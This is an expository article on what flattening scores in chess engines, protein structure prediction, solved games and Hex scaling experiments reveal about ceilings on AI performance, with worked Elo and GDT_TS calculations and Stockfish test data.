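# What plateaus in narrow superhuman domains reveal about general intelligence ceilings

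## Plateaus, ceilings and how performance is scored

Several AI systems outperform every person at a single task, and on some of those tasks the usual measure of performance has almost stopped rising. According to the documentation for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, the top programs now draw nearly every game against their equals when the opening is balanced. Protein structure prediction programs work out a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. The median score of the best predictions passed 90 out of 100 in 2020, rose slightly by 2022 and hardly changed in 2024, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

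A performance curve can flatten for several reasons, and the flattening alone doesn't show which one applies. The scale may be unable to measure further improvement, the task may have no room left for it, or the technique may need replacing. Greater intelligence may also stop being useful sooner than people expect, adding very little past a certain point in chess or protein science, and perhaps in any field. In that case, a general AI system far beyond human ability would gain less from that ability than many forecasts of its power and dangers assume.

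A narrow superhuman system is one that outperforms every person at one task or a small family of tasks. This definition is close to the top level of a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed for AI in general, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. Among narrow systems, the scale places the protein predictor AlphaFold, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish at that level. It places Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the Go program AlphaGo one level lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts both as superhuman, so the classification of these older systems varies, but nobody disputes that current chess programs are superhuman.

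A plateau is a stretch in which a performance score rises much more slowly than before, or stops rising, whatever the cause. A ceiling is a level of performance that no system could exceed on a given task or measure. Unlike a plateau, a ceiling cannot be observed directly in the data and must be established by argument. Headroom is the distance between a given level of performance, often the human best, and the ceiling.

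Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has almost no headroom. Good play on both sides always ends in a draw. An attentive adult can learn to secure that draw in an afternoon, and no machine, however intelligent, can then beat them. A little headroom remains against weaker opponents, because a program that sets traps will beat careless children more often than one that only avoids losing. Even in this game, the headroom depends on whether one counts results against the best opponents or against ordinary people.

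### Elo ratings

Chess players, Go players and the developers of game-playing programs mostly measure strength with the Elo rating, a relative scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It predicts a score, in which a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-D/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(-0.25) is about 0.56 and E comes to about 0.64, or 64 points from a hundred games. The stronger player might collect those points with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 28 wins, 72 draws and no loss at all. For a lead of 400 points, 10^(-1) is 0.1 and E is about 0.91, which amounts to odds of ten to one. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, warns against treating the expected score as a probability of winning, since well-matched players draw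 so often. (Draws also squeeze the rating differences between the strongest engines.)

After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − E), where K is a constant and E is the expected score. FIDE, the world chess federation, sets K at 40 for newcomers and 10 for established players above 2,400. A player who scores exactly as predicted keeps the same rating, so a rating keeps rising only if the player keeps scoring higher than predicted against a particular set of opponents.

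The formula uses only the rating difference D. Adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool leaves every prediction unchanged, so a rating means nothing until someone fixes an anchor within the pool. Two pools with different anchors do not share a scale, according to the Stockfish documentation, but people still compare ratings across them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares an engine rating of 3643, from a 2024 list of computer games, with Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2882 and derives an expected win rate of 98.8% for the engine. The formula does give 98.8% for a gap of 761 points, but as an expected score, not a win rate. The two ratings also come from pools whose members hardly ever play each other. The engine would certainly win the match, but the size of the gap lacks support. Measuring it directly would require a human who could take at least a handful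 of wins and draws from the engine.

Berg checked the formula against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between engines rated above 2,900. Players much weaker than their opponents did slightly better than the formula predicts in the human games, but slightly worse in the engine games.

Giving each player a single rating also assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this rule. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, proved that when no single scale can capture the players' advantages over one another, the ratings still have a unique equilibrium, but it depends on who plays whom. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at odds of ten to one. If A and C never meet, the ratings settle with A 400 points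 above B and B 400 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would beat C at a hundred to one, although C is actually the ten-to-one favourite. If a different pair never meets, another player comes out on top.

Most real games lie between the two extremes, with both a transitive and a cyclic part, according to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023). A program's rating can therefore stay on a plateau while the program gains or loses a serious weakness against an unusual style of play, as long as nobody in the pool plays that way.

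### The value of a game

The Elo scale has no maximum, but chess has a best possible result. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in a finite two-player game without chance or hidden information, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Working backwards from the end of the game shows why. Every finished position is a win, loss or draw for the player whose turn it would be. A position one move earlier is a win if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, and a draw otherwise. Repeating this step gives every position a value, all the way back to the start. A player plays perfectly by never making a move that worsens the result they can force.

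Nobody can carry out this procedure for chess, because the tree of possible games is far too large. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conclude that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess or Go. They add that this may matter little in practice, since very strong approximate play takes far less computation. An engine might already play perfectly in most of its games without anyone being able to prove it, and researchers can only estimate what rating a perfect player would have.

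A chess engine searches through its own moves, the opponent's replies and its answers to those replies. It drops most lines that look poor and follows the critical ones further. It evaluates the positions where the search stops by estimating which side stands better, then plays the move that leads to the best position it can reach against the opponent's strongest replies.

Perfect play does not guarantee the highest possible rating. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally perfect, including moves that make the draw easy for a weak opponent. A perfect player that chose among these moves at random could score worse against amateurs than an imperfect engine whose moves are harder to answer.

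### Scoring a predicted protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each amino acid has a carbon atom, the alpha carbon, that marks its place along the backbone. GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score, expresses how closely the predicted positions of these atoms match the positions that a laboratory has determined. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and looks for the fit that brings as many alpha carbons as possible within a set distance of their proper places. It does this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the form that *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* gives, the score is the average of the four fractions:

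GDT_TS = 100 × (N₁ + N₂ + N₄ + N₈) / (4L)

where L is the number of amino acids in the experimental structure and N₁ to N₈ are the numbers that fall within each distance.

If a prediction for a protein of 200 amino acids places 150 of them within 1 ångström of their measured positions, 180 within 2, 196 within 4 and all 200 within 8, the four fractions are 75%, 90%, 98% and 100%, and the score, their average, is just under 91. A prediction can therefore score above 90 with a quarter of the backbone more than an ångström out of place. A prediction with every alpha carbon 0.9 ångströms off scores 100, the same as one with no error. The score also ignores the side chains, the parts of each amino acid that branch off the backbone.

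Unlike Elo, GDT_TS has a fixed maximum. However, the experimental structure used as the reference has errors of its own, so a prediction can lose points for being right where the experiment was wrong. Scores also depend on which proteins the organisers choose. CASP, the biennial experiment in which research groups predict structures that laboratories have not yet made public, sets new targets every time. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* accounts for this by tracking ColabFold, a prediction service that hardly changed between the 2022 and 2024 rounds. On a stricter version of GDT_TS that halves the distance cutoffs, the best group's average rose from 71.6 to 77.4, while ColabFold's rose from 64.7 to 72.2. The targets had probably become easier, which would account for most of the apparent progress.

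### Four causes of a plateau

A score can level off for any of these reasons:

- Measurement limit: the score cannot register further improvement, as when a predicted protein already has every alpha carbon within 1 ångström of its reference.
- Task limit: the task itself allows nothing better, as in noughts and crosses between two competent players.
- Method limit: the algorithm, training data or computing power in use can go no further, though another approach could. A chess program that examines every legal move gets stuck at a depth of 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves, by the Stockfish documentation's estimate, and engines that discard most branches search far deeper.
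- Limit of intelligence: a bound holds for any reasoning system across tasks, whatever its design. Signals cannot outrun light and erasing information costs energy, for instance, so no physical reasoner can think arbitrarily fast.

A limit in a task stops every intelligence as surely as a limit on intelligence itself does, but it applies only to that task. For example, no player can improve on perfect play in noughts and crosses, but this does not limit how well an intelligence can perform in medicine.

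It is hard to identify the cause of a plateau from scores alone, a problem Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) encountered when they studied 60 tests of language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate statistically and are near the highest attainable score. If the scores are close together but not near the highest attainable score, they call the test stagnated, and the reason may be noise, an insensitive test or a weakness the models share. Nearly half of the 60 tests showed saturation.

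Akhtar and colleagues' index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best model by the expected statistical error to get a ratio R, then computes exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the error. Because true ceilings are rarely known, the best score so far is used instead. On a test with 10,000 questions, if the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 90%, the index is about 0.78. If they score 32% and 30%, it is about 0.91, which counts as more saturated even though the best model still gets about two thirds of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier tests could again separate models once a new kind of model arrived.

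Identifying the cause of a plateau requires evidence beyond the performance curve. If a finer score shows improvement that the old score missed, the old score caused the apparent plateau. If a new method breaks the plateau, that suggests the old method was the limit. A proof of the best possible result can establish that the task itself sets the limit. A limit of intelligence is the hardest to establish, because a future system might succeed even if every existing one fails.

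### The argument from plateaus to a general ceiling

The inference from narrow domains to intelligence at large has three premises:

1. In domains where AI systems far exceed people, scores level off.
2. They level off because little better is possible there for any intelligence.
3. What holds in these domains holds in general.

If all three are true, a general AI system would fairly soon reach a level beyond which extra intelligence achieves little.

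*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a related but milder argument, drawing from chess the lesson that superintelligence is not omnipotence. It grants that AlphaZero could easily beat all of humanity combined, but notes that the program, learning without human games, rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses chess for nearly the opposite purpose, as proof that human ability is no ceiling for AI, and reports finding no principled argument that progress should stop at the level of the best humans. The two positions are compatible, because machines can pass the best human and still fall well short of omnipotence. Genewein and colleagues hold both views. How far AI can go beyond the best humans remains in dispute.

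The second premise, that little better is possible, could also be true for two different reasons. The task may leave no room for improvement, as with perfect play in noughts and crosses, or better play may exist that no physical reasoner could ever find, as may be true of chess. Only the latter would begin to suggest something about reasoners in general, and so support the third premise.

Engine rating lists and test matches in chess, ratings in Go, and successive rounds of CASP can show whether scores level off. Other evidence is relevant to whether much better performance is possible: estimates of how far the best play falls short of perfect play, the weaknesses that opponents have found in superhuman Go programs, the experimental error in protein structures, and the gains from more computing power or new methods. Whether the findings extend to general intelligence depends on how closely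 other tasks resemble board games and protein folding. Formal definitions of general intelligence are relevant to that question, as are results in forecasting and persuasion, where no set of rules determines the best achievable outcome.

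## Chess engines: when ratings stop showing improvement

Chess engines are still getting stronger, but they draw so often from balanced openings that much of the improvement doesn't show up in their Elo ratings. A rating curve that flattens for this reason isn't evidence that the engines have no better moves left to find.

### How draws shrink a rating lead

The Stockfish documentation gives the example of a match that ends in 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. With half a point for each draw, the winner scores 58.5 out of 100. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference turns a score S, written as a fraction, into a lead:

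D = 400 × log₁₀(S / (1 − S))

For S = 0.585, the ratio in brackets is about 1.41 and the lead is about 60 points. If the 79 draws are excluded, the same engine scores 19 out of 21, so the ratio is 9.5 and the lead is about 390 points.

Both figures are valid. A lead of 60 correctly predicts the score of another such match. The figure of 390 measures how one-sided the decisive games were, but it leaves out the 79 games in which the losing engine managed to hold a draw.

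The share of draws also limits the stronger engine's Elo lead. If a fraction d of the games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the others, its lead is 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d). The lead can be at most 191 points when half the games are draws, 35 when 90% are and 7 when 98% are. In *Stockfish 17.1*, Uski reports a hobbyist match of 400 one-minute games between versions 17.1 and 17 that produced 391 draws. The older version won seven games and the newer one won two, a difference within the margin of error. If the newer version had won all nine, its lead would still have been less than 8 points.

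Draws are less common when the engines differ more in strength. In *Perfect book 2023 no longer perfect?*, nmcrazyim5 found that Stockfish still won more than 10% of its fast games against each of three strong rivals, starting from a balanced set of openings.

### Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14

The Stockfish project's wiki page "Useful data" reports games between Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 14 under conditions that separate the effect of draws from the effect of strength. The engines played in pairs of games, each taking White once in the same opening. One set of openings was balanced and the other gave White a clear advantage. The engines played both sets at two speeds, with either 10 seconds each plus 0.1 seconds per move or 60 seconds each plus 0.6 seconds per move. They played 35,840 pairs under each of the four conditions.

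| Openings | Time per engine | Elo lead of Stockfish 17 | Pairs won | Pairs level | Pairs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 s + 0.1 s | 108 | 19,151 | 16,073 | 616 |
| Balanced | 60 s + 0.6 s | 72 | 13,475 | 22,234 | 131 |
| Unbalanced | 10 s + 0.1 s | 165 | 28,889 | 6,509 | 442 |
| Unbalanced | 60 s + 0.6 s | 164 | 30,376 | 5,269 | 195 |

In the slower games, Stockfish 17 leads the older engine by 164 Elo from unbalanced openings and by 72 from balanced ones. A 72-point lead corresponds to an expected score of only about 60%, but Stockfish 17 won 103 game pairs for every pair it lost.

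Giving the engines six times as long to think narrowed the gap between them by one measure and widened it by another. Stockfish 17's lead from balanced openings fell by a third, from 108 to 72, but its ratio of won to lost pairs rose from 31 to 103. Stockfish 14 saved many games that it would have lost at the faster speed, so about 6,000 more pairs finished level, while Stockfish 17 almost stopped losing pairs.

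The unbalanced-opening lead hardly moved, but it also has a soft cap. In 81% of the slower pairs, Stockfish 17 scored one and a half points out of two, typically by winning with White and drawing with Black. An engine that did so in every pair would score 75%, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo. To exceed that, it would also have to win from the bad side of the opening. The steady lead of about 164 Elo therefore also hides a change in the pair results, with Stockfish 17 going from 65 pairs won for each one lost to 156 won for each one lost.

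Compression of this kind set in as the engines improved. The wiki also reports a tournament between older versions at the very fast speed of 5 seconds plus 0.05 per move. Stockfish 8 finished 96 points above Stockfish 7 from unbalanced openings, and 97 and 87 points above it from two balanced sets. By the step from Stockfish 14 to 15, the unbalanced set showed a gain of 74 and the balanced sets only 50 and 42. A rating curve from balanced openings would have bent downwards there, while the unbalanced one kept rising at close to its old rate. (Both curves jump at Stockfish 12, which introduced neural-network evaluation.)

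The top engines have little left to gain at avoiding losses to near-equal opponents from balanced openings, so if the rating is meant to measure that task, the plateau is a limit of the task. If the rating is meant to measure how well engines play chess positions in general, the plateau is a limit of the measurement, because other tests still reveal differences that balanced-opening scores no longer show.

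### Openings that favour White

From a balanced opening, the weaker engine can make several small errors and still draw. If White starts with an advantage close to what it needs to win, a single inaccuracy by either engine is more likely to change the result.

The computer-chess tester Stefan Pohl builds sets of such openings from human games. He explains in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024* that he takes games between players rated at least 2,200, cuts them after six or eight moves and keeps the positions that still have both queens. The engine KomodoDragon then evaluates each position for ten seconds. The mildest set contains positions it scores at 0.85 to 0.94 in White's favor, on a scale where 1 traditionally means an extra pawn.

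Pohl tried the openings in matches of 1,000 games between Stockfish 16 and a rival engine, Torch 1. From one balanced set, Stockfish won 64 games, lost 20 and drew 916, for a lead of 15 Elo. From a mildly unbalanced set, it won 335, lost 96 and drew 569, for a lead of 85 Elo. Stockfish won a similar share of the decisive games in both matches, 76% and 78%. Its lead grew because the unbalanced set produced about five times as many decisive games.

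Too large an opening advantage reverses the benefit. In the most unbalanced of these matches, Stockfish won 430 games and lost 241, and its lead fell to 67 Elo. When an opening is winning for White, each engine wins once as White, so the pair of games doesn't show which engine is stronger. Pohl recommends openings that lead to draws in 45% to 60% of games.

The Stockfish project adopted one of Pohl's sets of unbalanced openings for testing proposed changes to the engine. Pohl wrote in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* that he expected the draw rate in these tests to fall from around 90% to around 50%. A comment quoted in the announcement acknowledges that the new openings would somewhat favour changes that help in sharp positions. The forum thread *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening* quotes a later assessment that the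 experience had been good overall, although in one case the Elo measured from balanced openings differed quite a bit from the Elo measured from unbalanced ones.

Some users think many positions in the project's current set are too imbalanced. In the discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, one of them let a copy of Stockfish search twice as many positions as its opponent, and it still lost 122 of 1,000 games. The maintainers replied that they might filter out some positions but saw no urgent need to change the set.

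Ratings from unbalanced and normal openings do not mix well. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman warned that if some testers use one kind and others use the other, the rating differences between engines will mostly depend on how many games each engine played from each kind (Kaufman (2021), in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released*). An engine could then rise or stall on a rating list without any change in its play.

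### Game pairs and thinking time

The Stockfish wiki proposes a measure that depends much less on the openings. It counts pairs of games instead of single games and discards the level pairs:

G = 100 × log₁₀((2W₂ + W₁) / (2L₂ + L₁))

Here W₂ is the number of pairs an engine wins by 2–0 and W₁ the number it wins by 1½–½, while L₂ and L₁ are the corresponding losses. In the slower games from balanced openings, Stockfish 17 won 1,196 pairs by 2–0 and 12,279 by 1½–½. It lost 131 pairs by ½–1½ and none by 0–2. The ratio is 14,671 to 131, or 112, which gives a game-pair Elo of 205. The game-pair Elo from unbalanced openings is 221.

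The two kinds of opening differ by 16 points in game-pair Elo, compared with 92 in ordinary Elo. The game-pair figures are further apart in the fast games, at 155 and 185. A tenfold change in the ratio is also worth only 100 points in game-pair Elo, compared with 400 in ordinary Elo, so a game-pair Elo of 205 can't be compared with an ordinary lead of 72 by subtracting one from the other.

Because game-pair Elo discards level pairs, an engine that won 30 pairs out of 36,000 and lost 10 would get the same score as one that won 27,000 and lost 9,000. As two engines approached perfect play, their game-pair difference could stay large even though almost every pair was level. The measure is good at showing which engine makes fewer mistakes that change the result, but not how often those mistakes occur.

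Testers can also compare two engines by giving the weaker one more thinking time until the match is even. The ratio of the two thinking times then measures the stronger engine's advantage and, unlike a rating lead, doesn't depend on how Elo is defined. The wiki puts this ratio at about 6 for the fast games and 16 for the slower ones.

The result for fast games comes from direct tests. With six times as much time as Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 trailed by 7 Elo from unbalanced openings and led by 5 from balanced ones. The figure of 16 for slower games is an extrapolation, because the published data stop at a factor of eight, where Stockfish 17 still led by 46 Elo from unbalanced openings and 7 from balanced ones. For both kinds of opening, raising Stockfish 14's time from four to eight times its opponent's cut Stockfish 17's game-pair lead from about 100 points to about 50, so one more doubling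 should roughly erase it.

These handicap matches show that the same Elo lead can come with different ratios of pairs won to pairs lost. In the slower games, Stockfish 17 led the opponent with eight times as long by 7 Elo from balanced openings, and won three times as many pairs as it lost. In the fast games, it led the opponent with six times as long by 7 Elo from unbalanced openings, but won only 1.2 times as many pairs as it lost.

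The time factor depends on both the gap between the engines and how much extra computing power helps, so its rise from 6 to 16 doesn't prove that Stockfish 17's advantage nearly tripled. If extra time helps an engine less when it already has plenty, the older version needs a larger factor to close the same gap in quality.

### From Stockfish 17 to Stockfish 19

Stockfish's release announcements report rating gains that show no sign of stopping. Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 Elo over version 16, and Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 over version 17. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 when compared with version 17 rather than 17.1. Stockfish 19 followed in September 2026 with a gain of up to 44 over version 18.

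None of the announcements names the openings, but they were probably unbalanced, since the project's routine tests use unbalanced ones. In a May 2026 test of a small code change, two almost equal versions drew only 49% of about 308,000 games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260517-1851* (2026). Engines that close in strength would draw far more often from balanced openings.

In an independent test, *VLTC Stockfish testing*, Pohl (2026) matched Stockfish 19 against earlier versions for 3,000 games each. The games started from unbalanced openings, and each engine had 30 minutes plus 5 seconds per move. The ratings have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points.

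| New version | Compared with | Gain announced by the project | Gain in Pohl's ratings | Pairs won for each pair lost, as announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17 | Stockfish 16 | up to 46 | 35 | up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Stockfish 17 | up to 20 | 11 | close to 2 |
| Stockfish 18 | Stockfish 17 | up to 46 | 29 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | Stockfish 18 | up to 44 | 30 | more than 3 |

Pohl's gains are smaller than the announced ones throughout, because the announcements give the best figure ("up to") and his games are much longer, which leaves both engines fewer mistakes to exploit. Even so, Stockfish 19 finished 94 points above Stockfish 16, released in June 2023, a gain of about 30 points a year. The latest release gained as much in seven months as the previous one did in sixteen. The margins of error are too large to establish that progress has sped up, but nothing in the figures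 suggests a plateau.

White won 9,835 of the 27,000 games and Black won 40. At this level, an engine almost never wins from the worse side of an opening. A newer version outperforms an older one by winning more often as White and holding more draws as Black, which is a narrower skill than people usually mean by "strength".

A chess engine's rating can rise without the engine improving at everything in chess. In *Mate solving test SF19, SF18 and SF11*, Uski gave three versions of Stockfish ten seconds on each of 600 positions with a forced checkmate 16 to 126 moves away. Stockfish 11 found 288 of the mates, Stockfish 18 found 268 and Stockfish 19 found 243, while another engine, Huntsman, found 443. Judged by long checkmates alone, Stockfish would seem to have been getting worse for years. Stockfish discards most of the moves it could examine, which can hide the quickest mate but helps it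 win games, where any winning move will do.

### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players may use engines freely and can spend days or weeks on a move, so their games show what happens when thinking time is almost unlimited. Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd World Championship final, played from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, attributes one of the wins to a clerical error. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), the opponent must have registered the wrong move, and Edwards's second win was over someone who had apparently defaulted in almost every game. The 120 games between the other players produced one ordinary decisive result.

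Players lost more games in earlier finals. In the 24th, which began in 2009, the bottom two players lost eight and six of their 16 games, three of them by default, according to the crosstable in *World Championship 24 Final*, from the sport's international federation (ICCF). In the 29th, which ran from 2015 to 2018, the last-placed player lost only three (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*). The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The remaining games may be slightly more likely to produce a winner, since a player who sees winning chances has a reason to play on.

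With results like these, the final standings barely measure chess ability. A mistyped move or an absent opponent can decide the world title. In that respect, the championship has plateaued much more completely than the engine tests have.

The draws fit the view that engines with enough time make almost no decisive mistakes from normal openings. But they would also occur if both players relied on similar engines with the same blind spots, because neither would punish the other's errors. Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, argues that engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawn structure is fixed, and that his own ideas guided the manoeuvring in his best recent games.

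His game against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final shows both the strength and the weakness of that claim. Edwards planned to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to the third rank, which would leave the rest of Black's position vulnerable. It took him 37 moves to induce one step of the advance. He believed he could force the next step, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried another route and drew after 119 moves. The Spectator reports that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win this one game. The draw doesn't show whether the engines had missed an important plan or whether Edwards, an expert with powerful computers, had misjudged the position for months.

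### Matches at material odds

A match without a handicap between a top engine and a person is about as uninformative as a match of 98% draws, because the engine wins almost every game. If the human drew two games out of 100 and lost the rest, the Elo formula would give the engine a lead of about 800 points. With one draw the lead would be about 920, and with none it would have no finite value. One lucky draw could therefore change the estimate by more than the whole gain from Stockfish 16 to Stockfish 19.

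A handicap brings the score back into a measurable range. At material odds, the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece. The *Elo Win Probability Calculator* defines a player as one pawn stronger than an opponent if they score 50% after giving up a pawn, and notes that people described playing strength by odds in the mid-19th century. Such a handicap has no fixed Elo value, because an extra pawn is worth more rating points at some levels of play than at others.

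In 2014 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played two games against Stockfish 5 with an extra pawn and lost 1.5–0.5, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Two games are too few for a precise measurement, but they showed that an extra pawn was not obviously enough to make up the difference. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine, has since played grandmasters after giving up a knight or even its queen. Larger handicaps can distinguish between engines when games without a handicap no longer do, since two programs that both beat a grandmaster 100–0 on equal terms might score very differently without a knight.

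Such a match partly measures a different skill. An engine that starts a knight down is almost certainly lost against perfect play, so it can win only if the human makes a mistake. It does better by keeping the position complicated, avoiding exchanges that make the extra knight easier to use, and choosing threats that a person is likely to overlook. Sometimes that means choosing a move whose refutation is easy to miss over one that loses more slowly but is simpler to play against.

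An engine could therefore improve at knight odds by learning how people err, without coming any closer to perfect play. Its results against people could keep rising after matches between top engines had stopped showing improvement. A program might also eliminate its last rare mistakes against other engines without getting any better at confusing a grandmaster.

Odds matches also expose a limit that no amount of engine skill can overcome. A lone king cannot deliver checkmate, so no engine can win with one, even against a beginner. The best possible engine would score 50% against a given human at some handicap between removing one pawn and removing everything but the king. That handicap measures how much material superior play can replace, and it varies with the opponent and how much time they have to think.

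## How far the best players are from perfect play

Nobody knows how much better than today's engines a chess player could be. In some simpler games, researchers have worked out what perfect play achieves, so they can measure how far any player falls short of it.

### Solved games

An ultra-weak solution of a game gives the result of perfect play, but not necessarily a way to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that guarantees this result from the starting position against any opponent. A strong solution covers every position that can arise, including those that follow mistakes by both players.

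*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) weakly solved checkers, proving that either player can force a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, but the proof could leave out most of them. The team worked backwards from the end of the game to find the value of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forwards from the opening until the lines they needed reached this database. Of roughly 300 three-move openings, they had to solve only 19. Grandmasters had expected a draw for decades. The best of them, Marion Tinsley, lost three games between 1950 and 1991, so a player whose only aim was to avoid losing could have improved little on his record.

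Othello has far more positions, about 10²⁸. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) showed that perfect play also leads to a draw, after a search of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. This is another weak solution, so the program cannot lose from the starting position but may fail to punish an opponent's blunder.

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. It involves luck and hidden cards, so even a perfect player loses many hands. Perfect play here means a strategy that no opponent can beat on average when the players take turns as dealer. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a strategy, Cepheus, that the best possible opponent could beat by only 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand.

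"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" calls the game "essentially weakly solved" because a lifetime of play would be too short to distinguish so small a loss from bad luck. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand's result is about 5 big blinds, so at the 95% level the lifetime average is uncertain by 1.64 × 5/√61,000,000, or about a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

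### The Hex experiment

Hex is especially useful for studying plateaus because its board can be any size, so a researcher can enlarge the game and see what happens to a learning program's ceiling. Two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex can't end in a draw, so it avoids the compression that hides progress in chess.

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Like AlphaZero, the models learned by playing against themselves and using a search through possible moves to improve on the neural network's first choice. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, 1,024 games per pairing.

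The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and give every weaker player a negative rating. The best models tied with MoHex over 128 games.

Each model's rating began at the level of random play, climbed and then levelled off. For each board size, Jones took the best rating that any model had reached with a given amount of computing power. These best ratings also levelled off, but only at zero. In between they rose along nearly straight lines, which Jones fitted with one formula:

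Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the board's side length. On a 9×9 board, 10¹⁵ operations give a rating of 7,650 − 3,870 − 4,400 = −620. Ten times as many operations raise the rating by 510 points, to −110. After another tenfold increase the formula would give +400, but the rating stops at zero because no player can do better than perfect play.

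The formula gives these ratings for the three largest boards:

| Training operations | 7×7 | 8×8 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | −780 | −1,210 | −1,640 |
| 10¹⁴ | −270 | −700 | −1,130 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0 | −190 | −620 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0 | 0 | −110 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 9×9 board, three tenfold increases in computation add 510 rating points each, and the fourth adds 110. The last gain is smaller because play has reached the highest rating possible on that board, though someone who saw only the ratings might conclude that the method was reaching its limit. At 10¹⁵ operations, the same method has stopped improving on 7×7 but is still improving at its full rate on 9×9.

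Perfect play takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations on the 8×8 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on the 9×9 board, and each step up in board size multiplies the number by about seven. Jones also found that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well, and that ten times as much training could replace about fifteen times as much search during play. A player with twice as much computing power as its opponent won roughly two games in three.

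The experiment also contains another kind of plateau. A small network can level off below zero, short of perfect play, while a larger one continues to improve, which shows a limit of the method. A network that levels off at zero has reached the limit of the task. The two curves can look the same, and distinguishing them requires a perfect opponent like MoHex.

The distance from random to perfect play also grows with the board. Jones writes that it grows by 500 Elo for each step in board size, but the fitted parameters give 270. With those parameters, random play is at −240 Elo on the 3×3 board and −1,860 on the 9×9 board. The 9×9 figure is close to the 2,000-point gap that Jones reports elsewhere for that board. At 500 points a step, the six steps from 3×3 to 9×9 would add 3,000 points, which is more than the whole gap, so 270 must be right.

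Headroom therefore depends on the game, and larger games have more of it. If the fit held for a 19×19 board, which is well beyond the data, random play would be about 4,600 points below perfect play, and perfect play would take about 270 million times as much computing power as on a 9×9 board. A program trained by this method would probably stop improving for lack of computing power long before it reached perfect play.

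### Regan's bound on chess ratings

Chess has no equivalent of MoHex. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical models of chess skill, has instead tried to bound the highest possible rating from below the ceiling. His seminar notes, the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), contain an argument with three steps:

1. A strategy is "top-class" if it can expect at least 25% of the points against every possible opponent.
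2. The best current engines are top-class if they run on ordinary hardware with two hours plus 30 seconds per move, and if their play is slightly randomised.
3. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25% is 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or about 191 points, below the opponent.

If Stockfish 17 is top-class, no player can be rated more than about 191 points above it. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* gives Stockfish 17's rating as 3,640, so the maximum would be about 3,830. Regan rounds the gap to 200 points, places the maximum in the 3,800s and treats 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

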